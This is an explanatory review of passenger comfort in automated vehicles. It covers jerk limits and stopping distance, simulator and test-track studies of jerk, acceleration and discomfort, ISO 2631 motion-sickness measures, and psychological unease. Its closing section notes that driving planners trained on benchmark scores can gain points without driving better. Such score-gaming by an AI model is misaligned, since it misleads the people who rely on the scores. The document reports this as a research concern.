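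A jerk limit adds much less stopping distance in ordinary driving than in hard braking, because gentle braking takes less time to build up. A car slowing from 20 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop without a jerk limit, and 8 metres more with a limit of 2.5 metres per second cubed. A planner that detects the need to stop early enough can therefore keep the ride smooth with little extra stopping distance.

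Limiting jerk at the end of a stop adds even less distance. Easing off the brake from a deceleration a over a time T adds only aT²/24, which accounts for the 12-centimetre difference between the two stops at the traffic light. Even at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a jerk limit of 2.5 metres per second cubed would add just 1.4 metres at the end of the stop, compared with 22.6 metres at the start. The ISO limit covers only the jerk at the start.

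### Why comfort limits must give way

A car that kept to the ISO limit in every situation could not meet the cut-in requirement in UN Regulation 157. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision whenever TTC is above 1.18 seconds. With jerk limited to 2.5 metres per second cubed and braking to 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a TTC of 1.9 seconds, even if it reacts instantly. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) warns that enforcing ISO's limits in models of how one car follows another can make traffic unstable or even cause collisions.

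Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using 10,000 recorded traffic scenes of about nine seconds each. With their method for keeping a learned policy within each profile, the share of vehicles that collided rose as the limits tightened:

| Limits | Vehicles that collided | Vehicles that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 98.74% |
| Aggressive profile | 1.65% | 96.89% |
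| Normal profile | 2.27% | 92.73% |

The profiles also limit acceleration, so the jerk limits cause only part of the increase. The top row probably exaggerates the effect too, because the unlimited version can switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, which no real car can do. The difference between the two profiles is better evidence, since a real car could drive within either. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the aggressive limits do little harm to performance, based mainly on how many vehicles reached their goals, but they acknowledge that comfort limits restrict defensive reactions.

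They suggest a looser profile where a car needs a wider safety margin. Bae and colleagues instead treated jerk as a penalty that the planner can incur to avoid a worse outcome. In production cars, adaptive cruise control commonly keeps to the comfort limit, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) overrides that limit when a collision is imminent.

Whichever method a developer chooses, the software has to lift the jerk limit early in an emergency. If the car in the stopping example starts at 2.5 metres per second cubed and switches to 12.65 after one second, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 38. But software that lifts the limit too readily will brake hard for false alarms, which endangers the traffic behind.

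A shuttle bus has less freedom to brake hard, because an emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor. Driving slowly can keep both them and the people outside safe. A bus that keeps to the limits set by Bae, Moon and Seo needs about 290 metres to stop from 80 km/h, the maximum speed in their simulation, but 18 metres to stop from 18 km/h.

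## What experiments found about jerk and discomfort

A jerk limit can add tens of metres to a hard stop, so developers need to know how much it improves comfort. Experiments support such limits less strongly than their wide use suggests. Passengers consistently dislike strong acceleration, but once researchers account for acceleration, jerk explains little more of the discomfort. In the most detailed experiment on short motions, higher jerk was associated with slightly less discomfort.

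### Short pulses in a moving simulator

De Winkel and colleagues seated 23 university staff and students, aged 29 on average, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform gave them 136 pulses of motion in random order. Each pulse pushed them one way and then equally hard the other way, so the platform finished at rest.

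The pulses had two shapes. In a sinusoidal pulse, acceleration followed a smooth wave. In a triangular pulse, it rose and fell in straight lines, so jerk was constant between sudden changes of direction. The peak acceleration A and peak jerk J fix how long each pulse lasts:

$$T_{\text{sinusoidal}}=\frac{2\pi A}{J}\qquad T_{\text{triangular}}=\frac{4A}{J}$$

The sinusoidal pulse lasts 0.86 seconds and the triangular one 0.55 seconds when both have a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s² and a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

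De Winkel and colleagues planned to combine six peak accelerations, from 0.4 to 2 metres per second squared, with six peak jerks, from 0.5 to 15 metres per second cubed. The platform could move only about half a metre in each direction, which ruled out all pulses at the lowest jerk and most of those that combined high acceleration with low jerk. They presented each of the remaining 34 pulses forwards, backwards, to the left and to the right. At 2 metres per second squared, no pulse lasted longer than a second. Both stops at the traffic light are longer and harder than any of these pulses.

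Participants first felt an average pulse, which counted as 100, and then rated the discomfort of the others in proportion, so a pulse that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven labels, from "Excellent" to "Terrible". De Winkel and colleagues used these labels to convert everyone's ratings to a common scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more discomfort.

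### What acceleration and jerk each contributed

A statistical model fitted to all the participants together gives these effects, with the other properties of the pulse held constant:

| Change in the pulse | Change in discomfort (points) |
|---|---|
| Peak acceleration from 0.4 to 2 m/s² (forward, sinusoidal) | +3.7 |
| Peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ | −0.7 |
| Sideways instead of forward, at 1 m/s² | +0.7 |
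| Backward instead of forward, at 1 m/s² | +0.2 |
| Triangular instead of sinusoidal, at 1 m/s² | −0.6 |

Acceleration had by far the largest effect, and it raised discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants. In separate models for each person, higher jerk was associated with less discomfort for twelve people and more for six, with no clear difference for the other five. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain these differences.

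De Winkel and colleagues estimated that, for a forward sinusoidal pulse with a jerk of 8 metres per second cubed, the typical participant would call accelerations up to 0.89 metres per second squared "Good", those up to 1.23 "So-so" and those above 2.12 "Terrible". The limits were 0.10 lower for backward pulses and 0.25 lower for sideways ones.

De Winkel and colleagues expected forward motion to be the most comfortable because the seat supports the back. The difference in comfort between forward and backward motion was small, perhaps because every forward pulse ended with an equally strong backward push. Sideways pulses never pressed the participants into the backrest, and the seat held them less firmly.

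### Shorter pulses were less uncomfortable

The model predicts less discomfort at higher jerk, but the experiment can't show whether the higher jerk or the shorter push made the difference. When the shape and peak acceleration are fixed, the only way to raise the jerk is to shorten the pulse. In a sinusoidal pulse with a peak of 1.1 metres per second squared, raising the jerk from 8 to 15 metres per second cubed cuts the duration from 0.86 to 0.46 seconds. The model predicts 0.4 points less discomfort for this change.

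Duration is the more plausible explanation. After the experiment, some participants said the high-jerk pulses ended too quickly to bother them, while others found the stronger kick unpleasant. The preference for triangular pulses also suggests that duration matters, because at the same peak acceleration and jerk, a triangular pulse is 36% shorter than a sinusoidal one and reaches only half the speed.

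De Winkel and colleagues also divided each discomfort rating by the pulse's peak acceleration, then grouped the pulses by frequency. Discomfort relative to peak acceleration was highest for the longest pulses, which lasted at least 1.3 seconds if sinusoidal and 1.5 seconds if triangular. They conclude that high jerk may still make discomfort worse, and that a comfort measure may need to include both jerk and duration.

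Later papers disagree about this result, partly because the abstract contradicts itself. According to one sentence, higher jerks and shorter pulses were more comfortable, but according to another, discomfort fell as pulses got longer. The results and discussion sections make clear that shorter pulses were less uncomfortable. *Investigating comfort-oriented optimization of eco-driving cruising strategy* (Xue, Ballo and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding correctly. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gets the effect of duration right but reverses the effect of pulse shape, reporting that sinusoidal pulses were more comfortable.

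*Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) makes a more consequential error. It credits de Winkel and colleagues with finding a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality, and uses this to justify penalising jerk when training a driving system. De Winkel and colleagues found a strong, roughly linear effect of acceleration, and a weak effect of jerk in the opposite direction. Their experiment therefore doesn't support penalising jerk, though doing so may still be sensible.

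### How the ISO 2631 models performed

ISO 2631 is the international standard for people's exposure to vibration and shock. Its vibration model filters the acceleration to give more weight to the frequencies that people find most uncomfortable, then takes the RMS of the result. Its shock model, meant for predicting harm to health, estimates how the spine responds and combines the peaks of that response:

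$$D=\left(\sum_i A_i^6\right)^{1/6}$$

Because of the sixth power, the largest peak dominates. Two equal peaks give a dose only 12% higher than one peak does.

De Winkel and colleagues tested both, along with a model of how the inner ear senses motion. For each participant they calculated how much of the variation in ratings each model explained:

| Model | Variation explained (median) |
|---|---|
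| ISO 2631 vibration model | 24% |
| ISO 2631 shock model | 61% |
| Inner-ear model | 64% |
| Their own statistical model | 75% |

The vibration model did badly because it predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas the participants reported less. It is meant for sustained vibration, so its failure on single pulses is not surprising. The shock and inner-ear models probably did better because their output closely followed peak acceleration.

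The statistical model does better in the comparison, but it also accounts for direction and pulse shape. De Winkel and colleagues say its main advantage is that it accounts for direction, so little of the improvement can be due to jerk. They also warn that the model doesn't extend to pulse shapes other than the two they used, and braking in traffic has a different shape from both.

### Braking profiles on a test track

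Real braking lasts longer than these pulses, and passengers can usually see why the car is slowing. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) drove 36 people aged 19 to 63 around a German test track in an automated Volkswagen Golf. The participants sat in the driver's seat, with a safety driver beside them. The car slowed for two bends and a speed-limit sign, and stopped at a stop sign.

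Two of the three braking profiles imitated a professional chauffeur, who lifted off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then gradually applied the brake. The third increased the braking in one step, as many driver-assistance systems do. The last column below adds up the squared jerk while braking builds up, a calculation similar to RMS jerk:

| Profile | Jerk (m/s³) | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Summed squared jerk (m²/s⁵) |
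|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Two steps, gentle | 1.0, then 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Two steps, firm | 1.0, then 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.10 |

Participants rated each manoeuvre from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). All three profiles averaged above 6, and the differences between them just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). Nearly everyone gave ratings at the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. The situation mattered more than the profile, with the stop sign averaging 6.6 and the bends and the speed-limit sign averaging 6.3 to 6.4.

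Rankings were more informative. Participants put the gentle two-step profile first significantly more often than the firm one, but not significantly more often than the one-step profile. In interviews, they used "sporty" and "jerky" most often for the firm profile.

Horn and colleagues partly attribute this to jerk, and say the gentle profile had the lowest initial jerk. But by their own figures, it began with a jerk of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the one-step profile. Their explanation works only for the second stage of braking. Judged by peak jerk, the one-step profile would be best and the other two equal, which doesn't match the participants' preferences. The summed squared jerk does match, but so does peak deceleration, so the experiment can't show which of them passengers disliked.

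The differences in jerk may also have been too small to feel. Horn and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which the just noticeable difference in jerk averaged 0.53 metres per second cubed. The one-step and gentle two-step profiles differ by 0.4 at the start and 0.3 later.

The test-track passengers were far more tolerant than the people in the simulator. De Winkel and colleagues would class a backward sinusoidal pulse of 1.5 metres per second squared as "Bad", yet the firm profile reached that deceleration and still averaged above 6 out of 7. Their model would predict even more discomfort at the low jerks on the track, because it associates low jerk with long pulses. The model should not be applied to ordinary braking. The simulator participants had no view, and several complained that the pulses were unpredictable, whereas the track participants could see the bend or the sign, and the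 dashboard showed them the next manoeuvre.

### Watching the road or playing a game

Horn and colleagues had every participant experience each profile twice, once while watching the road and once while playing a simple game on a smartphone. Eye tracking confirmed that the game distracted participants, who looked at the road 72% of the time without it and 7% of the time with it.

Playing the game had no statistically significant effect on comfort, although the result was again borderline (p = 0.051). Half the participants said they were so absorbed that they barely noticed the car's movements, and eleven could not tell at least two of the profiles apart. Six found the bends disturbing while they played, and three felt too unsafe to play freely.

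An earlier German study by Festner found that distracted passengers were less comfortable than attentive ones when the car moved too abruptly. The two results are compatible because the braking on the test track was mild. The game was also unusually absorbing, and someone reading a document or drinking coffee may notice a jolt that a player would miss, so the test-track result doesn't show that distracted passengers in general will tolerate rougher driving.

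*Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge and seven co-authors, 2026), a newer test-track study, used stronger braking. Its 41 participants rode in an automated car that slowed at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres per second squared. They generally preferred the two lower rates, but accepted 3.5 when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly at a crossing, presumably because they could see why the car had to brake hard. At a blind junction, the deceleration affected comfort more than the presence of another vehicle did.

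### Whether jerk adds anything once acceleration is known

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct road test, reported in *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers Considering the Vehicle Motion State*. A trained driver took 36 volunteers around a Chinese proving ground, three at a time. Each volunteer experienced nine accelerations from rest to 60 km/h, nine stops from 60 km/h and eighteen turns, and pressed a button after each to record whether it was uncomfortable.

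When the car was speeding up, higher jerk was associated with more discomfort. But when Wang and colleagues put acceleration and jerk into the same regression, only acceleration had a significant effect. For braking and turning, jerk wasn't a significant factor.

They then trained a neural network to predict the answers from different sets of measurements, and tested it on 207 ratings that were almost evenly split between comfort and discomfort:

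| Measurements used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Jerk | 69% |
| Acceleration | 75% |
| Acceleration and jerk | 79% |
| Both, plus the passenger's sex and susceptibility to motion sickness | 84% |

Predictions from jerk alone were clearly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Adding jerk to acceleration gained four percentage points, or about eight more correct answers out of 207, which is small enough that chance could account for it. Wang and colleagues also looked at the test results when deciding how long to train the network, which may have inflated all four figures. Two facts about the passenger improved the prediction at least as much as jerk did.

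Other research found a larger role for jerk. Horn and colleagues cite work by Bellem and others in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did. In a later simulator study by Bellem's group, passengers disliked braking that began with a rapid jerk lasting two seconds. A jerk that lasts two seconds also produces a large change in acceleration, so this result doesn't separate the effect of jerk from that of acceleration either.

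Xue and colleagues studied electric cars that save energy by repeatedly speeding up and coasting. They used a driving simulator to find the levels of jerk that people consider noticeable, annoying and unbearable. In preliminary tests, people had judged comfort similarly in the simulator and a real car. When the researchers later ranked driving strategies by jerk, the order agreed with people's comfort ratings. However, they left acceleration out of the analysis, reasoning that these cars don't need to accelerate hard. Their results show that jerk can rank similar gentle manoeuvres by comfort, but not that it improves on predictions from acceleration alone.

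### Why the two are hard to separate

In ordinary driving, acceleration and jerk rise together. If a driver always takes one second to build up the braking, the average jerk during the build-up is 1.5 metres per second cubed for a stop at 1.5 metres per second squared, and 3 metres per second cubed for a stop at 3 metres per second squared. No statistical method could separate their effects on discomfort in such data, because every harder stop would also have higher jerk. Real drivers vary the build-up time, but probably not enough to make acceleration and jerk independent.

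In the braking tests that Guo and colleagues plan, halving the stopping distance doubles the constant deceleration needed, and if the build-up takes equally long, it doubles the jerk too. Separating the two requires controlling the build-up time as well:

| Build-up time (s) | Jerk in a stop at 1.5 m/s² (m/s³) | Jerk in a stop at 3 m/s² (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Comparing the two stops in the same column would show the effect of jerk at a fixed deceleration, and comparing the two with a jerk of 3 would show the effect of deceleration at a fixed jerk. These stops last several seconds, unlike the simulator pulses, so halving the build-up time barely changes their duration. An automated car can repeat them precisely, and passengers would have to rate each one without knowing which was coming.

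The same design could test the end of a stop, which has the least evidence. Jerk is most likely to add information there, because peak deceleration can't distinguish between the gentle and abrupt stops at the traffic light. De Winkel and colleagues note that they did not test the block-shaped accelerations that occur in abrupt braking.

### Why passengers disagree about the same motion

Passengers in the same car disagree about whether a ride is uncomfortable, so even a perfect measurement of the car's jerk could not predict what every passenger would report. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort*, fixed smartphones to the upper backs of 60 passengers aged 21 to 28 and recorded how they swayed during braking, acceleration, turns and lane changes. After each manoeuvre, the passengers reported whether they had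 felt discomfort.

The researchers found 82 cases in which one passenger found an ordinary stop uncomfortable and another passenger in the same stop did not. In 46 of these, the two were of the same sex and similarly susceptible to motion sickness. The uncomfortable passenger's upper back decelerated 18% harder on average than the other passenger's and tipped 31% faster. When the car slowed sharply and immediately sped up again, it tipped more than twice as fast.

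Xu and colleagues conclude that the swaying caused the discomfort. It may have, but a passenger who is already uneasy may also sit or brace differently and so sway more. Either way, the car's jerk was the same for both passengers, so it can't explain why only one was comfortable. A more supportive seat could reduce the sway without changing how the car drives.

How comfortable passengers find a given level of jerk may also depend on how they drive themselves. Peng and colleagues had 24 people rate three automated driving styles on 24 sections of a simulated British road, and compared the results with how each person drove the route. Sideways and rotational movements affected comfort more than speeding up and slowing down did. Participants were also more comfortable when the car's forward and backward jerk resembled that of their own driving.

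The direction a passenger faces changes which limit applies. Braking accelerates a forward-facing passenger backwards, a rear-facing passenger forwards and a passenger on a sideways bench to one side. In the simulator, for short sinusoidal pulses with a jerk of 8 metres per second cubed, the upper end of "So-so" was 1.13 metres per second squared for backward acceleration, 1.23 for forward and 0.98 for sideways. De Winkel and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other seating arrangements because the participants had their eyes closed. But everyone sat in the same car seat, with a belt and a neck collar, and a flat bench gives less support.

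A single limit for all passengers would therefore have to suit the least tolerant people in the least supportive seats, making it stricter than most others need. A developer can set a looser limit for belted passengers facing forwards, provided they state what share of those passengers it is meant to satisfy. Most participants in the simulator and the two Chinese road studies were in their twenties, so a robotaxi company would need to check that share with older passengers before relying on it.

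## Discomfort that jerk does not capture

A car can keep its jerk low for a whole journey and still leave a passenger nauseous or frightened. Slow, repeated changes in speed and direction produce very little jerk but cause nausea. Fear depends on how the car behaves around other people and vehicles, which jerk does not measure.

### Why slow oscillation causes sickness

*Beyond Seasickness* (Bos, Diels and Souman, 2022) describes the most widely accepted explanation of motion sickness, which is that the brain constantly predicts how the body will move and people get sick when the prediction keeps disagreeing with what they sense. Drivers suffer less than passengers, probably because they know when they are about to brake or turn. Bos and colleagues consider this explanation largely compatible with another theory, that unstable posture causes motion sickness.

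Slow oscillation is a particular problem because the inner ear can't distinguish acceleration from tilt. Braking at 1 metre per second squared affects its sensors the same way as leaning forward by about 6 degrees. Irmak, de Winkel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual motion perception parameters and motion sickness frequency sensitivity in fore-aft motion*, explain that the brain separates the two by frequency, treating slow changes as tilt and fast ones as movement. One hypothesis is that sickness peaks at an intermediate frequency, where the signal is about equally likely to be tilt or movement.

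Most of the early evidence on motion sickness comes from ships. According to the review *Moving in a Moving World*, people get sick from vertical oscillation at 0.1 to 0.5 hertz, and most of all at about 0.16 hertz, or one cycle every six seconds. Later experiments found similar responses to horizontal oscillation. A car following an unsteady lead vehicle can easily speed up and slow down at these frequencies.

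### The motion sickness dose value

ISO 2631, the standard whose vibration model did badly on short pulses, has a separate method for sickness. It first filters the acceleration so that oscillation at about 0.17 hertz counts most. Slower and faster oscillation counts less, and anything above 1 hertz hardly counts. The motion sickness dose value (MSDV) then adds up the squared result over the journey:

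$$\mathrm{MSDV}=\left(\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt\right)^{1/2}$$

Here a_w is the filtered acceleration and T is the duration. For a mixed group of men and women, the standard estimates the percentage who will vomit as one-third of the dose. Suppose a car's acceleration oscillates at 0.17 hertz with a peak of 1 metre per second squared. After 20 minutes the dose is 24.5, which predicts that 8% of passengers will vomit. After 80 minutes the dose and the predicted percentage have both doubled. Peak jerk and RMS jerk would be the same after 80 minutes as after 20, so neither reflects how sickness builds up.

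Jerk also gives most weight to the wrong frequencies. For a sinusoidal acceleration with peak A and frequency f,

$$j_{\text{peak}}=2\pi f A$$

An oscillation with a peak acceleration of 1 metre per second squared has a peak jerk of 1.3 metres per second cubed at 0.2 hertz, close to the frequency that causes the most motion sickness. At 2 hertz the peak jerk is 12.6, but oscillation that fast causes almost no sickness. A jerk limit of 2.5 would therefore allow the slower oscillation, which makes people ill, and rule out the faster one, which is unpleasant for other reasons.

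The standard has serious limitations for cars. It is based on vertical motion in ships, whereas slow acceleration in cars comes mostly from braking and turning. *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* cites later road research that supports using the dose for horizontal motion too. The standard also predicts only vomiting, but car passengers usually feel unwell or ask the driver to stop long before they vomit.

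Bos, Souman and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness*, therefore measured the symptoms that come before vomiting. They moved 96 people up and down, forwards and backwards, or sideways for up to 20 minutes at a time, always with a peak acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Sickness peaked at 0.23 hertz, and at higher frequencies it was well above what the ISO weighting implies. The researchers conclude that the standard grossly underestimates carsickness.

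At 0.2 hertz, the motion in this experiment had a peak jerk of 2.5 metres per second cubed. The ISO standard for adaptive cruise control averages jerk over one second, and by that measure the motion would just meet the standard's limit at motorway speeds. A cruise control could therefore comply with the limit and still produce motion close to the most sickening in the experiment.

Irmak and colleagues found no such peak in a 2021 experiment. They moved 23 blindfolded people forwards and backwards for up to 30 minutes at frequencies from 0.15 to 0.5 hertz, keeping peak acceleration the same. Average sickness did not differ significantly between frequencies, though the frequency that affected people most varied greatly between individuals. The pandemic cut the experiment short, and only 12 people completed all five sessions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But peak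 jerk more than tripled between the lowest and highest frequencies, from 1.9 to 6.3 metres per second cubed, without a clear increase in sickness.

Developers already report the dose value for simulated driving. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a value 66% lower than that of the best older method tested. The study had no passengers, and driving through a single roundabout rarely makes anyone vomit. The dose also grows with time, so a car can lower it by finishing the drive sooner.

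### Reading and looking away

What passengers look at can matter as much as how the car moves. Irmak, Pool and Happee (2020), in *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness*, drove people in a slalom at 25 km/h for up to 30 minutes, swinging from side to side at 0.2 hertz. Eighteen people did this twice, once with a normal view of the road and once with cardboard blocking the windows. They rated their sickness from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and the drive ended early for anyone who reached 7, moderate nausea:

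| View | Average sickness rating | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2.3 | 33% |
| Blocked | 4.2 | 66% |

The driver aimed for the same motion both times, so jerk can't explain the difference. The slalom was much harsher than normal driving, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.4 g, and the participants were more prone to sickness than average. Still, an earlier study on ordinary roads in Southampton also found about twice as much sickness when passengers could see only the inside of the car. The view may matter less in straight-line braking, since blocking it made no difference to sickness in a laboratory test of purely forward and backward motion at 0.1 hertz.

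Someone reading in a car can still glimpse the road. In *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (Irmak, de Winkel and Happee, 2025), 22 people read short texts on a laptop in the back seat while a driver took them around Delft, in the Netherlands, for up to an hour. On the same scale, the typical participant's average rating was 2.1, meaning mild symptoms without nausea. Nobody repeated the drive without reading, so the study doesn't show how much the reading contributed to the symptoms.

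In ordinary driving, the car's acceleration changed slowly. Forward and backward acceleration was concentrated between 0.01 and 0.04 hertz, and sideways acceleration between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz. An oscillation with an amplitude of 1 metre per second squared at 0.04 hertz has a peak jerk of only 0.25 metres per second cubed. However, these frequencies are below those that cause the most motion sickness, so the smaller amount of motion near 0.2 hertz may have caused more of it.

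All these cars had human drivers. A direct test of automated driving has been planned at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. An automated Lincoln would use several jerk profiles on the route of an earlier human-driven study, with about the same trip time for each. Mcity's *Quantifying the Effect of Automated Driving on Consumer Acceptance* lists the project as in progress under the 2021 budget year. Machine Design's *Motion Sickness* describes the university's earlier test drive as 20 minutes long, with about 25 braking events and 75 turns. Passengers completed the drive both with and without a tablet task that involved reading and typing.

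Automation will probably make carsickness more common, because it turns drivers into passengers and frees them to read. Bos, Diels and Souman estimate that 60 to 70% of passengers get carsick at some time. Only about 30% of people in cars today are passengers, so roughly 20% of occupants are affected. In a fully automated car everyone is a passenger, so the share would rise to 60 to 70%. These figures count everyone who has ever felt carsick, and the share who would be ill on any one trip is much smaller. In a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, cited in *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity*, 46% had experienced motion sickness in the previous five years.

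### Unease in a smoothly moving car

Cruising at a constant speed produces no jerk but can still make passengers uneasy. Su and Jia (2024), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, put 20 people in a moving simulator for 27 automated journeys. They pressed a button whenever they felt uncomfortable, and pressed harder when the discomfort was worse. On two motorway journeys, they reported mild discomfort for as long as the car cruised at 55 mph, apparently because that speed was too slow for the road.

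Closeness to other vehicles had a larger effect. Eighteen of the 20 people were significantly more uncomfortable when the car was following another vehicle closely than when the road ahead was clear. The odds of discomfort were more than three times as high while following as while accelerating. Su and Jia attribute this to the nearby vehicle, though a car also makes small speed corrections when it follows another. They recorded the button ten times a second, and successive readings from one person are not independent, so their tests probably overstate the statistical significance of the results.

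Participants also disliked lane changes to the right more than those to the left. Su and Jia point out that participants sat on the left of the car and could see less of the traffic on the right. Right turns were also worse than left turns, but they are usually tighter where people drive on the right, so the motion may have been rougher.

The Leeds simulator study by Peng and colleagues measured the car's position as well as its motion. Two of its three driving styles replayed real people's driving, one cautious and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning model that planned only one second ahead and kept close to the middle of the lane. The cautious style was the most comfortable. When the researchers later analysed each stretch of road separately, the car's distance from the centre of the road had no significant effect on comfort. This is weak evidence that closeness to objects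 does not cause discomfort, because the simulated road had parked cars and hedges but no moving traffic or pedestrians.

Oncoming traffic could also change how people want a car to take bends. In the Leeds study, passengers were more comfortable when the car turned through a larger angle, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a preference for cutting corners. Participants in a 2025 study by Haselberger and others instead preferred a car that cut corners less and reacted more visibly to oncoming vehicles.

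### Physical and psychological comfort

Peng's group used a discussion with eleven experts to develop a framework that separates physical from psychological comfort. Driving style affects both. Physical comfort depends on acceleration, vibration, noise, temperature and the seat, while psychological comfort depends on trust, feeling safe, and whether the car does what the passenger expects.

For *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a 20-minute ride through Delft. The passengers believed the car was driving itself, but a driver behind a screen was controlling it. The drivers had instructions to accelerate and brake gently and to keep well away from other road users.

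Most passengers enjoyed the ride. Sixteen talked about the distance to other road users, and ten about acceleration or braking. One man said he trusted the car more because it "keeps quite a lot of distance from cars in front". Despite the gentle driving, nine people reported negative feelings, mostly worries about safety and trust. Some were confused when the car gave way to pedestrians who did not have priority. The car also sometimes reacted slowly to traffic lights, which reminded passengers of a distracted driver.

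These counts show what people noticed but not how strongly it affected them, and the interviewers had asked about safety, trust and the surroundings. Passengers also saw the road only on video screens, and 20 of them mentioned this. Still, the interviews show that someone can feel physically comfortable but uneasy, or safe but physically uncomfortable, and a single comfort rating can hide this difference.

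### A smooth late stop or a firmer early one

A planner that minimises peak jerk may prefer to brake late. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop behind a stationary vehicle in either of two ways, both of which leave a gap of about 2.7 metres:

| Stop | Gap when braking starts (m) | TTC when braking starts (s) | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
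| Early | 81.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Late | 48 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2 |

The early stop has the higher peak jerk because its braking builds up in half a second, compared with 1.75 seconds for the late stop. Most passengers would probably still prefer the early stop, because they would see the car respond sooner and the braking would be less than half as strong. The early stop would also have the lower RMS jerk.

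No experiment seems to have tested this choice directly, but several results suggest the same answer. The older passengers in Delft preferred early, smooth braking and associated late braking with discomfort. Su and Jia's participants became uncomfortable when the car gave way to pedestrians, even though it stopped correctly. Su and Jia suspect it responded too late for people to feel sure it had detected the pedestrian. They also cite work by Bellem and others in which a stronger sideways jerk at the start of a lane change improved comfort, perhaps because it showed passengers that the car was acting.

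The two stops in the table differ in deceleration as well as timing, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of timing on comfort. A better experiment would repeat the same braking from a different starting point. For example, if the gentle stop at the traffic light began 10 metres earlier, the car would end up 13 metres behind the lead vehicle instead of 3. Jerk and deceleration would be the same throughout both stops, so any difference in comfort would come from how close the car got and how late it seemed to react.

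### How well combined models predict comfort

ISO 2631 also combines acceleration in all three directions into one comfort value:

$$a_v=\sqrt{k_x^2a_{wx}^2+k_y^2a_{wy}^2+k_z^2a_{wz}^2}$$

Each a_w term is the RMS acceleration in one direction, filtered for comfort rather than sickness, and each k is a weight. Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort*, calculated this value for three drivers and two cars on a 26-kilometre route near Bilbao. Forward and sideways acceleration contributed much more to discomfort than vertical acceleration. Values below 0.315 metres per second squared count as "not uncomfortable". A car cruising on a smooth road half a metre from a lorry would score well below that limit, because the value depends only on acceleration.

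The Leeds model comes closer to combining motion with surroundings. Peng and colleagues used eight measurements from each stretch of road to predict comfort on a scale from −5 to +5. For six of them, the table gives the effect of raising that measurement alone by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. Yaw is the car's rotation about a vertical axis.

| Peak value on the stretch of road | Change in comfort (points) |
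|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 |
| Yaw acceleration | −0.57 |
| Yaw rate | +0.37 |
| Forward or backward jerk | +0.34 |
| Forward or backward acceleration | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Distance from the road's centre | −0.07 (not significant) |

In Peng and colleagues' study, higher forward or backward jerk was associated with more comfort, as it was for the short pulses in de Winkel and colleagues' simulator. The route included no sudden braking, so this result provides little evidence about harsh stops. Sideways jerk may still have been unpleasant. Peng and colleagues left it out because it rose and fell almost exactly with yaw acceleration, which had a clear negative effect on comfort, so the data can't show whether people disliked sideways jerk or yaw acceleration.

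Together, the eight measurements explained only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings. Forward and backward jerk was one of the eight, so it could hardly have explained more on its own. The share explained rose to 47% when the model also accounted for the rater and the driving style. Some people gave consistently higher ratings than others, and the three styles differed in ways that the eight measurements did not capture.

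Neither Peng and colleagues nor Su and Jia tested their model against jerk alone, so nobody yet knows how much better a combined model is. The fullest model in Wang and colleagues' Chinese road test clearly outperformed jerk alone, but it did not include data on other road users. To measure what closeness adds, researchers would need to collect ratings in real traffic, fit one model with jerk alone and another that also includes distances and reaction times, and compare their predictions for passengers whose ratings were not used to fit either model.

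## What happens when driving software is scored and trained on these metrics

Researchers who compare driving software usually score comfort with fixed limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, rather than a model of what passengers feel. They score safety partly with a fixed limit on time-to-collision (TTC). Much of this work uses three public benchmarks: nuPlan and NAVSIM, which start from recordings of real traffic, and Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, a simulator with an artificial world. Developers also train planners on these scores, and a planner can then gain points without driving better.

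### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A simulated run starts from a recorded moment and lasts up to 15 seconds. The planner controls the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to it.

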